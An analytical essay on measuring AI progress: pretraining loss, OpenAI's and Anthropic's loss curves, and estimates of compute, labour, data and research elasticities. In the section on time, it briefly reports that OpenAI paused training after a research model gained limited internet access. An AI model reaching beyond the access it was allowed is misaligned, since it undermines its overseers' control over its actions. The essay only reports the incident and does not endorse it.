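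Real measures of AI progress differ as much. Douglas and Verstyuk estimate that computing resources doubled about every two years. If compute were the only cause of progress, its elasticity would be 0.2 for papers and between 0.67 and 0.8 for ASOTA.

In the two-line model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, the choice of measure affects the performance function G but not the returns to research effort, λ/β, which concern the compute that better algorithms save. A forecaster can therefore avoid some of the arbitrariness by converting each gain into the extra compute that would have produced it with the old methods. Researchers can convert pretraining loss most directly, because scaling laws relate it to compute.

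### Pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The pretraining loss shows how well the resulting "base model" predicts text that it has not seen:

L = −(1/N)·Σ log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

The sum covers all N tokens in the test text. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity is e^L, so researchers also call L the log-perplexity. A loss of 0.91 then means the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

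In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that AI developers use loss as a common measure of progress. He argues that most techniques for building AI harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so developers should track progress in prediction. Loss also changes smoothly, has no pass mark, and doesn't depend on a set of questions that models could eventually all answer correctly.

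Loss has a lower limit above zero, since no model can predict text perfectly. Loss values are comparable only when the test text and the way of dividing it into tokens stay the same. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so changing the tokeniser can raise the loss per token even if the model predicts the text as a whole just as well. Loss is also hard to translate into anything people care about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

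### OpenAI's 13 models

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on code from the company's codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

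In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

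This is more surprising than it may look. In a standard scaling law, loss approaches its lower limit L₀ as effective compute C grows:

L = L₀ + k·C^(−s)

If effective compute C grows at a constant rate n, loss falls at the rate s·n·(L − L₀). This rate shrinks as L approaches L₀, so the curve should flatten. If the same law held throughout, a sevenfold acceleration means that effective compute grew more than seven times as fast as before.

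The earlier rate was unusually slow, though. Most of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, almost three years later, and that OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from later stages of training. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR should have treated this as the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the methods that its researchers had accumulated in the meantime, and then scaled up into compute it already had. The gap of five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra leaves enough time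 for this, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four. The explanation needs no contribution from AI researchers. gw doesn't consider it certain, only the hypothesis that others have to beat.

From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year. At that average rate, OpenAI would take another year to get from 0.76 to 0.70, but at the rate since February it would take less than five months. If OpenAI was catching up, the average rate is the better basis for a forecast.

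Some of the bend may also be measurement error, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. It also changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if the figures don't correct for this, the flat stretch may hide some real improvement. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but doesn't rule it out.

METR is puzzled that neither the ECI nor METR's in-house index, the MCI, shows a matching break in 2026. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before answering. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. On this hypothesis, OpenAI may have gained mostly from longer reasoning before 2026 and more from better base models afterwards,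 with the total rising at a fairly steady rate.

### Anthropic's curve and what loss misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's losses, from the first Claude to its latest internal models (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Each company used its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, and that part of the contrast may come from OpenAI's flat period, since Anthropic's loss had kept falling. This supports gw's explanation for some of OpenAI's acceleration, but that explanation doesn't account for the faster fall at Anthropic, which had no comparable stall.

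In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

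| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed while the AECI rose by 22 points, about nine months of progress at the trend of 29 points a year. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3, but its AECI was 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

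Kaplan chose these examples to make a point, and they all come from the period when developers were adding reasoning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a broader estimate, based on reasoning models that anyone can download. At a given loss, their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. So about half of the progress in these models came from something other than better prediction, although Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models.

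Kaplan also objects to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan's reasons are that developers could shift the loss by changing how they train the model or format the test, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The first problem affects forecasters too, since a developer that changes its training data can alter the loss without a corresponding change in what its models can do.

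The compute that OpenAI used to teach o1 and o3 to reason would have a return close to zero in a production function with loss as its output, but would look extremely productive in one with the AECI as its output. A model can often do better on time horizons and capability indices by generating more tokens, so part of a higher score may come from the compute that runs the model during the test. A forecaster has to count that compute as an input.

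## Measuring compute, labour, data and time

Compute is the best-measured input, because manufacturers publish the speed of their chips and companies have to account for what they spend on them. Estimates of the compute used for one AI model are still often uncertain by a factor of three or more. Researchers' work is harder to measure, many developers keep their training data secret, and "time" can mean several things that belong in different parts of a forecasting model.

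### From chips and dollars to FLOP

The compute in a training run is

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves on useful calculations. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 makes a good example. Epoch AI, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. With 60,000 chips, 120 days (about 10.4 million seconds) and an assumed utilisation of 35%, the run used

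60,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (1.04 × 10^7) ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If the errors in the chip and duration estimates are independent, the 90th percentile for compute is about three times the 10th, even when utilisation is known exactly.

Forecasters often have to start from spending instead. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert between dollars and FLOP with the rental price of a chip. Turned round to give compute, their formula is

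FLOP = (spending ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

At $2 an hour, the run in the example cost about $346 million, and $1 billion would have bought about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Denain and Wu allow for prices between $1.50 and $3.

Utilisation also depends on the kind of work. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining on H800s, the version of the H100 that the Chinese companies in their study used. For reinforcement learning, in which chips generate text much of the time, they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, a dollar spent on reinforcement learning buys a bit less than half as many FLOP as a dollar spent on pretraining with the main-text figures, and about a seventh as many with the appendix figures. A developer that moves money from pretraining to reinforcement learning can therefore spend more in total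 but do fewer calculations.

Whitfill and colleagues converted OpenAI's R&D spending since 2018 into FLOP and admit that this took "guesswork" about chips, utilisation and prices. If the guesses are wrong by the same factor every year, the growth rate is still correct. An error that changes over time would distort the growth rate, and this could happen if developers switch to 8-bit calculations. Denain and Wu use a peak speed for 8-bit calculations that is 53% higher than for 16-bit, but each 8-bit calculation is less precise.

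### How fast compute is growing

Developers use many types of chip, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the estimates cover the compute a developer uses, which can differ greatly from what it owns because some developers rent most of the compute they use. For December 2025, Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind (1.01 to 2.55 million).

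The growth rate depends a lot on what one measures. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI with figures from *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You), *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li), and TechSpot's report on OpenAI's accounts.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that OpenAI uses (H100-equivalents) | 2024 and 2025 | About 4× |
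| OpenAI's R&D spending, including staff | 2024 to 2025 | 2.5× |
| OpenAI's compute spending | Trend as of November 2026 | 3× |
| Anthropic's compute spending | Trend as of November 2026 | 4× |
| Compute capacity, in 8-bit operations | One year, published November 2026 | 2.6× |
| Capacity to run AI agents | One year, published November 2026 | 4.6× |

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Compute can grow faster than spending, since a dollar buys more calculations as chips improve.

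Most of the gap between the first two rows is explained by a fall in the share of OpenAI's compute that went to R&D. R&D took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about half of its compute in 2025. If total compute quadrupled while the R&D share fell from 74% to 50%, R&D compute grew about 2.7-fold. A forecaster who used the fourfold figure in an idea production equation would overstate the growth in research inputs.

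Extending the fourfold growth far into the future would also be risky. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Their compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Once that share is large, their growth will depend much more on how quickly manufacturers can make chips.

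### Training, experiments and inference

Company accounts seldom divide compute the way a production function requires. The best-known estimate of such a division is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024.

| Use of compute | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other R&D: experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
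| Inference for customers | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on "training compute" and recorded $1 billion for research compute that it was writing off over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year write-off, so it counted $2 billion. If the write-off period was three years, R&D compute cost $6 billion, and the final runs' share falls from 9.6% to 8%. The inference figure leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

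Epoch AI estimated the cost of each model's final training run separately, and GPT-4.5 accounted for most of the total. About 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to something other than these final runs.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that had published their R&D compute costs before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. About 40% of MiniMax's training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

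These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to have lower utilisation, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between runs. If OpenAI's other R&D had half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs' share of FLOP would be 17.5%.

Misreading the label "training" can cause large errors in estimates of experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated each developer's experiment compute by dividing the total training compute of its known models by three, because OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. But the $3 billion that OpenAI called training probably included many experiments and unreleased models. On Epoch AI's figures, the rest of R&D cost about nine times as much as the final runs, so this method may put experiment compute too low by a factor of nearly thirty. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the fixed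 ratio is a serious limitation. A constant error would cancel out of their estimate of substitution, but they had no data on whether the ratio had changed.

The share of an AI company's compute that goes into a single training run has probably changed. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's total compute was quadrupling each year. OpenAI's inputs in 2025 would therefore appear to fall if measured by training runs and to rise if measured by chip counts.

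Developers also differ in how much of their compute spending goes to serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). OpenAI's share for customers in 2025 was much larger.

### Labour

Headcounts are the easiest measure of labour to obtain. Whitfill and Wu took theirs from the data company PitchBook, which does not separate researchers and engineers from product and operations staff. This wouldn't bias their results if the proportions stayed the same, but that is doubtful for research laboratories that have become large businesses. For example, if a company grows from 500 people, 60% of them researchers, to 4,000 people, 30% of them researchers, its headcount grows eightfold but its research staff only fourfold.

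Even total headcounts are uncertain. Since the end of 2023, media reports have put OpenAI's staff at about half the number that market-research firms give. Epoch AI's figures, which rely on media reports, imply that headcount grows about 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic. A rough guess from 2025 is that research staff at leading developers grows by about 50% a year, after allowing for differences in quality and for hiring in product and sales. If that is right, research labour has grown much more slowly than compute.

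Counting researchers gives a new graduate the same weight as someone who has led several successful projects. Economists often deal with this by dividing research spending by the wage of a typical skilled worker. A team of 100 that costs $300 million a year then counts as 300 researchers if the typical wage is $1 million. This works if pay reflects productivity, but if a rival's offers force the company to double everyone's pay, measured effort doubles although the same people are doing the same work.

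Good wage data is scarce too. Whitfill and Wu could calculate average pay from financial statements for DeepMind in 2014–2023 and for OpenAI in 2016–2018. For other years and companies, they used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. Total R&D spending is a poor substitute because it includes compute as well as labour. According to TechSpot, $10.59 billion of OpenAI's $19.18 billion R&D spending in 2025 went to Microsoft. Epoch AI has tried to break down the spending of three AI companies but could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

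Better payroll data would not solve the newest problem. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company says that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Whitfill and Wu's theoretical model adds this work to human labour:

L = H + A·K_inf/c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute for running AI systems, A is algorithmic efficiency, and c is the compute needed to run one AI that can replace one researcher. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough compute to run AIs equivalent to 500 more, its research labour, L, is 1,500. If it then doubles both its inference compute and its algorithmic efficiency without hiring anyone, L rises to 3,000.

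The formula requires an AI that is a perfect substitute for a researcher. Today's systems are much better at some research tasks than at others, so there is no single value of c to measure. Growth in FLOP may also be a poor guide to growth in AI labour. In Li's figures, the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much in a year as 8-bit compute did. The compute that runs AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time, so a forecaster has to avoid counting it as both labour and compute.

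Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their R&D is done by AI and how they allocate their compute. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argues that the "fraction of work done by AIs" is nearly useless, because having AI changes which work a company does. For example, if AI systems write thousands of software tests that nobody would have paid a person to write, their share of the work could approach 100% while research hardly speeds up. The commenter refers instead to serial labour acceleration, which is like making each researcher faster, and parallel labour acceleration, which is like hiring more researchers.

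### Data

Most models of AI progress have no separate term for data. The main reason is that the compute for training an ordinary language model is roughly

C ≈ 6·N·D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in its training text. If developers keep tokens and parameters in a fixed ratio, D is proportional to the square root of C. Quadrupling compute then doubles the data, and a separate data series would add no information.

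Whitfill and colleagues found a case in which it did. They compared the compute and time horizons of models in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, which range from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and in the Qwen 2.5 family. Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so compute rose about fiftyfold while data stayed constant, and the gains from compute seemed to level off at the top. A common scaling law suggests why:

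loss = L₀ + a·N^(−x) + b·D^(−y)

If D stays the same, a larger N reduces only the middle term. Whitfill and colleagues used this law to calculate the least compute that could have achieved each model's loss with the best balance of parameters and data. When they replaced actual compute with this figure, a common slope explained 94.9% of the remaining variation in time horizons, up from 90.6%. Without the adjustment, a forecaster might have mistaken the effect of too little data for an effect of compute.

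Data quality is usually counted in the algorithmic term, because removing bad text saves compute just as a better training method does. This is fine for describing past progress but less safe for a forecast, because a developer can remove the bad text only once.

Developers can also turn compute into data by using models to generate it. Denain and Wu count this synthetic data as R&D compute. But some data comes from another company's compute. According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran a campaign that extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. In a production function for MiniMax, the benefit would look like unusually productive researchers or experiments.

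Growth figures for data are also the least reliable, because leading developers rarely say how much text they use. If training compute grows fourfold a year and developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, data has to double every year, which is far faster than the supply of human writing grows. Token counts are even less informative for reinforcement learning, which needs tasks whose answers a computer can check.

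### Time

Calendar time can stand in for all the inputs that grow with it, but elapsed time can also limit progress directly. The simplest case is the duration of a training run. Duration is already part of C, so a model that included it as a separate input would count it twice. It is still worth recording separately, because developers can't keep extending their runs. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and the run takes twice as long, the developer's computing power has grown only 2.5-fold.

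The lag between research and release matters when forecasters match inputs to outputs. Denain and Wu assume that a developer spends R&D money one quarter before it releases the resulting model. The gap was longer for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the training run probably ended in September 2024, and OpenAI released the model in February 2025. If compute grows fourfold a year, misdating it by three months changes the input by a factor of 1.4, and misdating it by five months changes the input by a factor of 1.8.

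There is another lag in the idea production equation itself. When experiment compute starts to grow at a new rate, algorithmic progress takes time to adjust. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of the adjustment at a matter of months. Near the new steady rate, it is approximately

half-life = ln 2 ÷ (λ × growth rate of experiment compute)

With λ = 1, the lag is six months if experiment compute quadruples each year and twelve months if it only doubles. The effects of a slowdown in compute growth would therefore take longer to appear than those of the earlier boom.

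Some research steps also have to happen in order. A team that needs the result of one experiment to design the next can't run both at once, however many chips it has. Suppose such steps take up a fifth of a project's time. With ten times the resources, the rest takes a tenth as long, so the whole project takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Adding more resources could never make it more than five times as fast.

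The exponent λ only roughly captures how sequential work limits the speed of research. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times the research effort gives ten times the speed, and there is no ceiling on speed as effort grows. That may fit past data, in which research effort grew gradually, but still be wrong about a sudden hundredfold increase. Developers don't publish how much of their work is sequential, so forecasters have to guess.

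When OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026, time passed without the usual use of inputs. Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

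In a time trend, the eleven days of OpenAI's pause count the same as any others. A count of OpenAI's chips would not show the pause either, because the company still had them and may have used them for other work. Only a record of the compute that went into each model would show it, and the effect depends on what OpenAI did next. If it interrupted a 120-day run and later completed it, the model received the same compute and arrived eleven days late. If it kept to the original end date, the model received about 9% less compute.

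The pauses were too short to show which input matters most. METR's latest doubling time for the time horizon is 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about 7% in eleven days, far less than the error in measuring it for any one model.

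## Estimating how output responds to compute and to researchers

Researchers estimate the output elasticities of compute and labour in two main ways. The first, used by Douglas and Verstyuk, needs only budgets and no output data. If a laboratory spends its money well, its spending on each input reflects how much that input adds to output. The second fits the production function to records of researchers' inputs and results, as Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) did for computer vision in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. When the two elasticities are scaled to add up to one, these methods put compute's share between 0.2 and about 0.75, depending on the data.

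### Elasticities from budgets

Suppose a laboratory spends $20 million a year on compute and $80 million on staff. If it minimises its costs, the last dollar spent on each adds the same output, because otherwise it could gain output by moving money from one to the other. Raising compute by 1% costs $0.2 million and raising staff by 1% costs $0.8 million, so 1% more staff must add four times as much output as 1% more compute.

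Cunningham and colleagues derive the general rule. A cost-minimising firm buys an input X, at price p, up to the point where

p = μ × (extra output from one more unit of X)

Here μ is the cost of producing one more unit of output. Multiplying both sides by X gives

spending on X = μ × Y × (output elasticity of X)

Since μ and Y are the same for every input, spending on each input is proportional to its elasticity. With constant returns to scale, where 1% more of every input gives 1% more output, the elasticities add up to one, so each equals its input's share of spending. In the example, the elasticities are 0.2 and 0.8.

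Douglas and Verstyuk applied this reasoning to US industry statistics for 2017. In scientific research and development services, payroll was about 80% of value added, which is revenue minus purchases from other firms. They assigned the other 20% to capital and set the compute elasticity α at 0.20. They got about 0.45 for the whole US economy.

The 20% is a poor measure of spending on compute. It includes the return on buildings and instruments, and any profit. Douglas and Verstyuk call it an upper bound, because other inputs such as energy may account for part of it. But it also leaves out chips that a company rents from a cloud provider, because statisticians subtract purchases from other firms when they calculate value added.

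Budgets at AI companies look very different from those for university research. Epoch AI has published spending figures for Z.ai and MiniMax, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite US government figures for university research.

| Research | Period | What counts as compute or capital | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US university science and engineering | 2020 | Equipment and software | About 6% |
| US research and development services | 2017 | All value added except payroll | About 20% |
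| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million of R&D compute, against $72 million for staff | 72% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million of R&D compute, against $48 million for staff | 75% |

The companies' R&D compute figures include final training runs, which don't belong in an equation for research. Removing these runs, using Denain and Wu's estimates of their share, lowers both percentages to about 70%. Staff costs include people who do no research, and removing them would raise the percentages again. An older estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues attributes about a third of the cost of developing models to researchers' salaries, which also leaves most of the cost for compute. For a forecast about AI companies, 0.7 therefore fits the budgets better than 0.20.

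The choice of weights matters most when the inputs grow at different rates. To estimate the returns to research effort, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the average growth rate of the inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. They assume that researchers, experiment compute and efficiency all triple each year, so the returns are about 1 whatever the weights. Suppose instead that research compute grows 2.7-fold a year and research staff 1.5-fold, which are rough figures for OpenAI's compute and for staff at leading developers. If efficiency still triples, the returns are 2.1 with a weight of 0.20 on compute and 1.3 with a weight of 0.75.

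### When budgets mislead

A budget share equals an elasticity only if firms compete and spend optimally. Market power can make the two differ. If 10% of an industry's value added is monopoly profit and 80% is payroll, capital receives the remaining 10%. Its elasticity is then 10/90, or 0.11, but the method of Douglas and Verstyuk would put it at 0.20. If a company is so large that its hiring drives up wages, one more researcher costs it more than one salary, because it has to pay the others more too. It therefore stops hiring early, and its payroll share understates how much researchers add.

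Similarly, if a shortage keeps a company from buying all the chips it wants at the going price, the last chip it buys is worth more to the company than its price. The elasticity of output with respect to compute is then higher than compute's share of spending.

Economists can also underestimate labour's share by missing some forms of pay, as Erdil and colleagues warn. Stock is an obvious example at a young technology company, although Epoch AI's figures include it.

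Optimal spending is the more doubtful assumption for AI companies. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $27 million, so investors' expectations determined how much it could spend. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even when firms don't optimise, cost shares still reflect their beliefs about the value of each input. This evidence is useful but partly circular. If every developer buys chips because its managers think compute drives progress, cost shares will imply a high elasticity for compute whether or not the managers are right.

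### Five decades of papers, patents and chess ratings

Douglas and Verstyuk checked their elasticity against output. They measured the stock of computing capacity, K, by dividing each year's US investment in computers by the price of computing speed, then adding up the results after depreciation. Almost all of the growth in K came from falling prices. Labour, L, was the number of working computer systems analysts and computer scientists. They fixed α at 0.20 and estimated only the average of the productivity factor A for each output measure, which moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its slope.

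| Output measure | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Patents on artificial intelligence | 25 | 0.93 |
| Papers on artificial intelligence | 26 | 0.88 |
| Ratings of the best chess programs | 22 | 0.79 |
| ASOTA, their index of benchmark records | 14 | 0.73 |
| Predicting text (Penn Treebank) | 9 | 0.71 |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | 12 | 0.66 |

R² is the fraction of the variation in output that the model accounts for. Fixing α in advance counts in the model's favour, since nobody adjusted the slope to fit the data. But a high R² is easy to get when everything grows. If output follows a smooth exponential and a model predicts only half its growth rate, the errors in logarithms are half as large as the movements in output, so R² is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The benchmark results are therefore compatible with a model that misses half the growth, and even the 0.88 for papers would allow the growth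 rate to be wrong by about a third. Douglas and Verstyuk also acknowledge that a few decades of annual figures, each closely related to the last, are a small sample.

### Why papers double more slowly than compute

The model's best-known result is an explanation of why papers and patents have doubled about every ten years while computing resources have doubled about every two. In growth rates, the model is

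growth of Y = growth of A + 0.2 × growth of K + 0.8 × growth of L

If A and L stay constant, output grows a fifth as fast as compute, so it takes five times as long to double.

Labour has four times the weight of compute in this equation, so even slow growth in the workforce matters. Output doubles in 7.4 years if labour grows by 3% a year, and in 6.3 years if it grows by 5%. Douglas and Verstyuk's supplement shows that the AI-related workforce grew faster than total US employment, although its growth slowed substantially after 2000. For papers to double only every ten years while labour grew by 5% a year, A would have to fall by about 4% a year.

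The model's predictions also seem to rise too steeply, since papers and patents are mostly above them in the early decades and below them in the last one. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that capital's share may have been lower in the past, so that 0.20 overstates the early contribution of compute. Falling research productivity, as ideas became harder to find, would also fit the data. In that case the five-to-one ratio is partly a coincidence, because growth in labour offset the fall in productivity.

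Benchmark performance, by contrast, grew much faster than the model predicts. ASOTA and chess ratings doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, while the model predicts a doubling every ten. Douglas and Verstyuk think the most likely cause is their assumption that AI uses a constant fraction of all computing. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from the equivalent of 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If AI's fraction of computing grew in line with that, compute for AI doubled about every 17 months. The model then predicts that output doubles every seven years, which is still far slower than the benchmarks.

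Douglas and Verstyuk also cite an estimate that the training compute of milestone models doubled every six months from 2010 to 2022. With α at 0.20, output would then double every 2.5 years, much like ASOTA. But researchers also used that compute for the work behind their papers, and the number of papers did not grow faster to match, as Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge. If AI's fraction of computing had stayed constant, an α of 0.72, compute's share of Z.ai's budget, would explain ASOTA just as well, because compute that doubles every two years would double output every 2.8 years. The data constrain only the elasticity multiplied by the growth rate of compute, so an error in one can offset an error in the other.

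Douglas and Verstyuk find further support in scaling laws, whose exponents for compute are mostly between 0.05 and 0.15, not far from an α of 0.20. This is weak evidence because those exponents describe how one kind of model improves with a larger training run, whereas α describes a whole field's research. The exponents are also far from α if its true value is 0.7.

### A direct estimate from computer vision

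Besiroglu and colleagues estimated both elasticities from individual research papers. They used 136 models from 2012 to 2021, of which 96 classified images in the ImageNet dataset and 40 located objects in images from the MS COCO dataset. These tasks have clear measures of success, and many papers gave enough detail to work out the training compute.

They measured output as a new model's improvement over the baseline models other researchers were using at the time. They converted accuracy into odds so that gains near 100% wouldn't be understated. If the baseline is right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and a new model is right 80% of the time (4 to 1), the gain is ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

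They wanted their measure of labour to reflect researchers' skill as well as how many there were. They trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal rankings from the authors' records and institutions. The network had to compress this information about the authors into one number, which the team called "human capital". On papers kept out of training, this number predicted more than 55% of the variation in citations and journal rankings, roughly four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations.

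They then fitted

log(gain) = year effect + a·log(compute) + b·log(human capital) + error

with some further controls. The year effect stands for the knowledge available to everyone at the time, so a and b come from comparing papers published in the same year. The table gives the main estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is a/(a + b), the share of its budget that an optimising laboratory would spend on compute.

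| Task | Compute elasticity, a | Human capital elasticity, b | Implied compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.111 (0.021) | 0.246 (0.086) | 31% |
| Object detection | 0.246 (0.106) | 0.352 (0.165) | 41% |
| Both | 0.145 (0.022) | 0.278 (0.088) | 34% |

In the combined estimates, doubling compute increases the gain by about 11%, doubling human capital by 21%, and doubling both by 34%. The elasticities add up to 0.42, whereas Douglas and Verstyuk assume a total of one, so the two results are easiest to compare by compute share. This share ranges from 29% to 44% across versions, including those with a time trend, and is significantly above 15% in all of them.

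The estimates for object detection are imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.45 for the compute elasticity. The combined estimate is steadier. It stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 when Besiroglu and colleagues grouped the papers into periods of 6, 12 or 18 months, and leaving out a few papers made little difference. The data also supported an elasticity of substitution close to 1, the value the Cobb–Douglas form assumes.

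I would trust the compute share less than the standard errors suggest, because human capital has no natural unit. Squaring every team's human capital score would keep the teams in the same order but halve b from 0.278 to 0.139, raising the implied compute share from 34% to 51%. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is hard to interpret. The compute elasticity doesn't depend on the choice of scale, so it is the safer number to reuse.

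The compute figures cover only final training runs, whose share of all research compute varies from project to project. Random variation of this kind makes compute look less useful than it is. Selection bias may have the opposite effect, because researchers who use a lot of compute and use it well may be more likely to report it.

### What later estimates measure

Newer work has far more data on compute but leaves out researchers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, and estimated separate effects for the release period and the developer.

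Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer, adjusted for guessing, by 0.79 (standard error 0.19), which would take a model from 50% correct to about 69%. For the larger half of the models from major developers, the increase was 0.47 (0.12), which would take the same model to about 61%. For the smaller half it was 1.10 (0.24). A forecaster who applied the overall figure to the largest models would therefore overestimate their improvement in log-odds by a factor of about 1.7. Some of the difference may come from poor data, because the compute figures for 16 models, including large proprietary ones, are an outside website's estimates, and random errors in those figures make the estimated effect of compute smaller.

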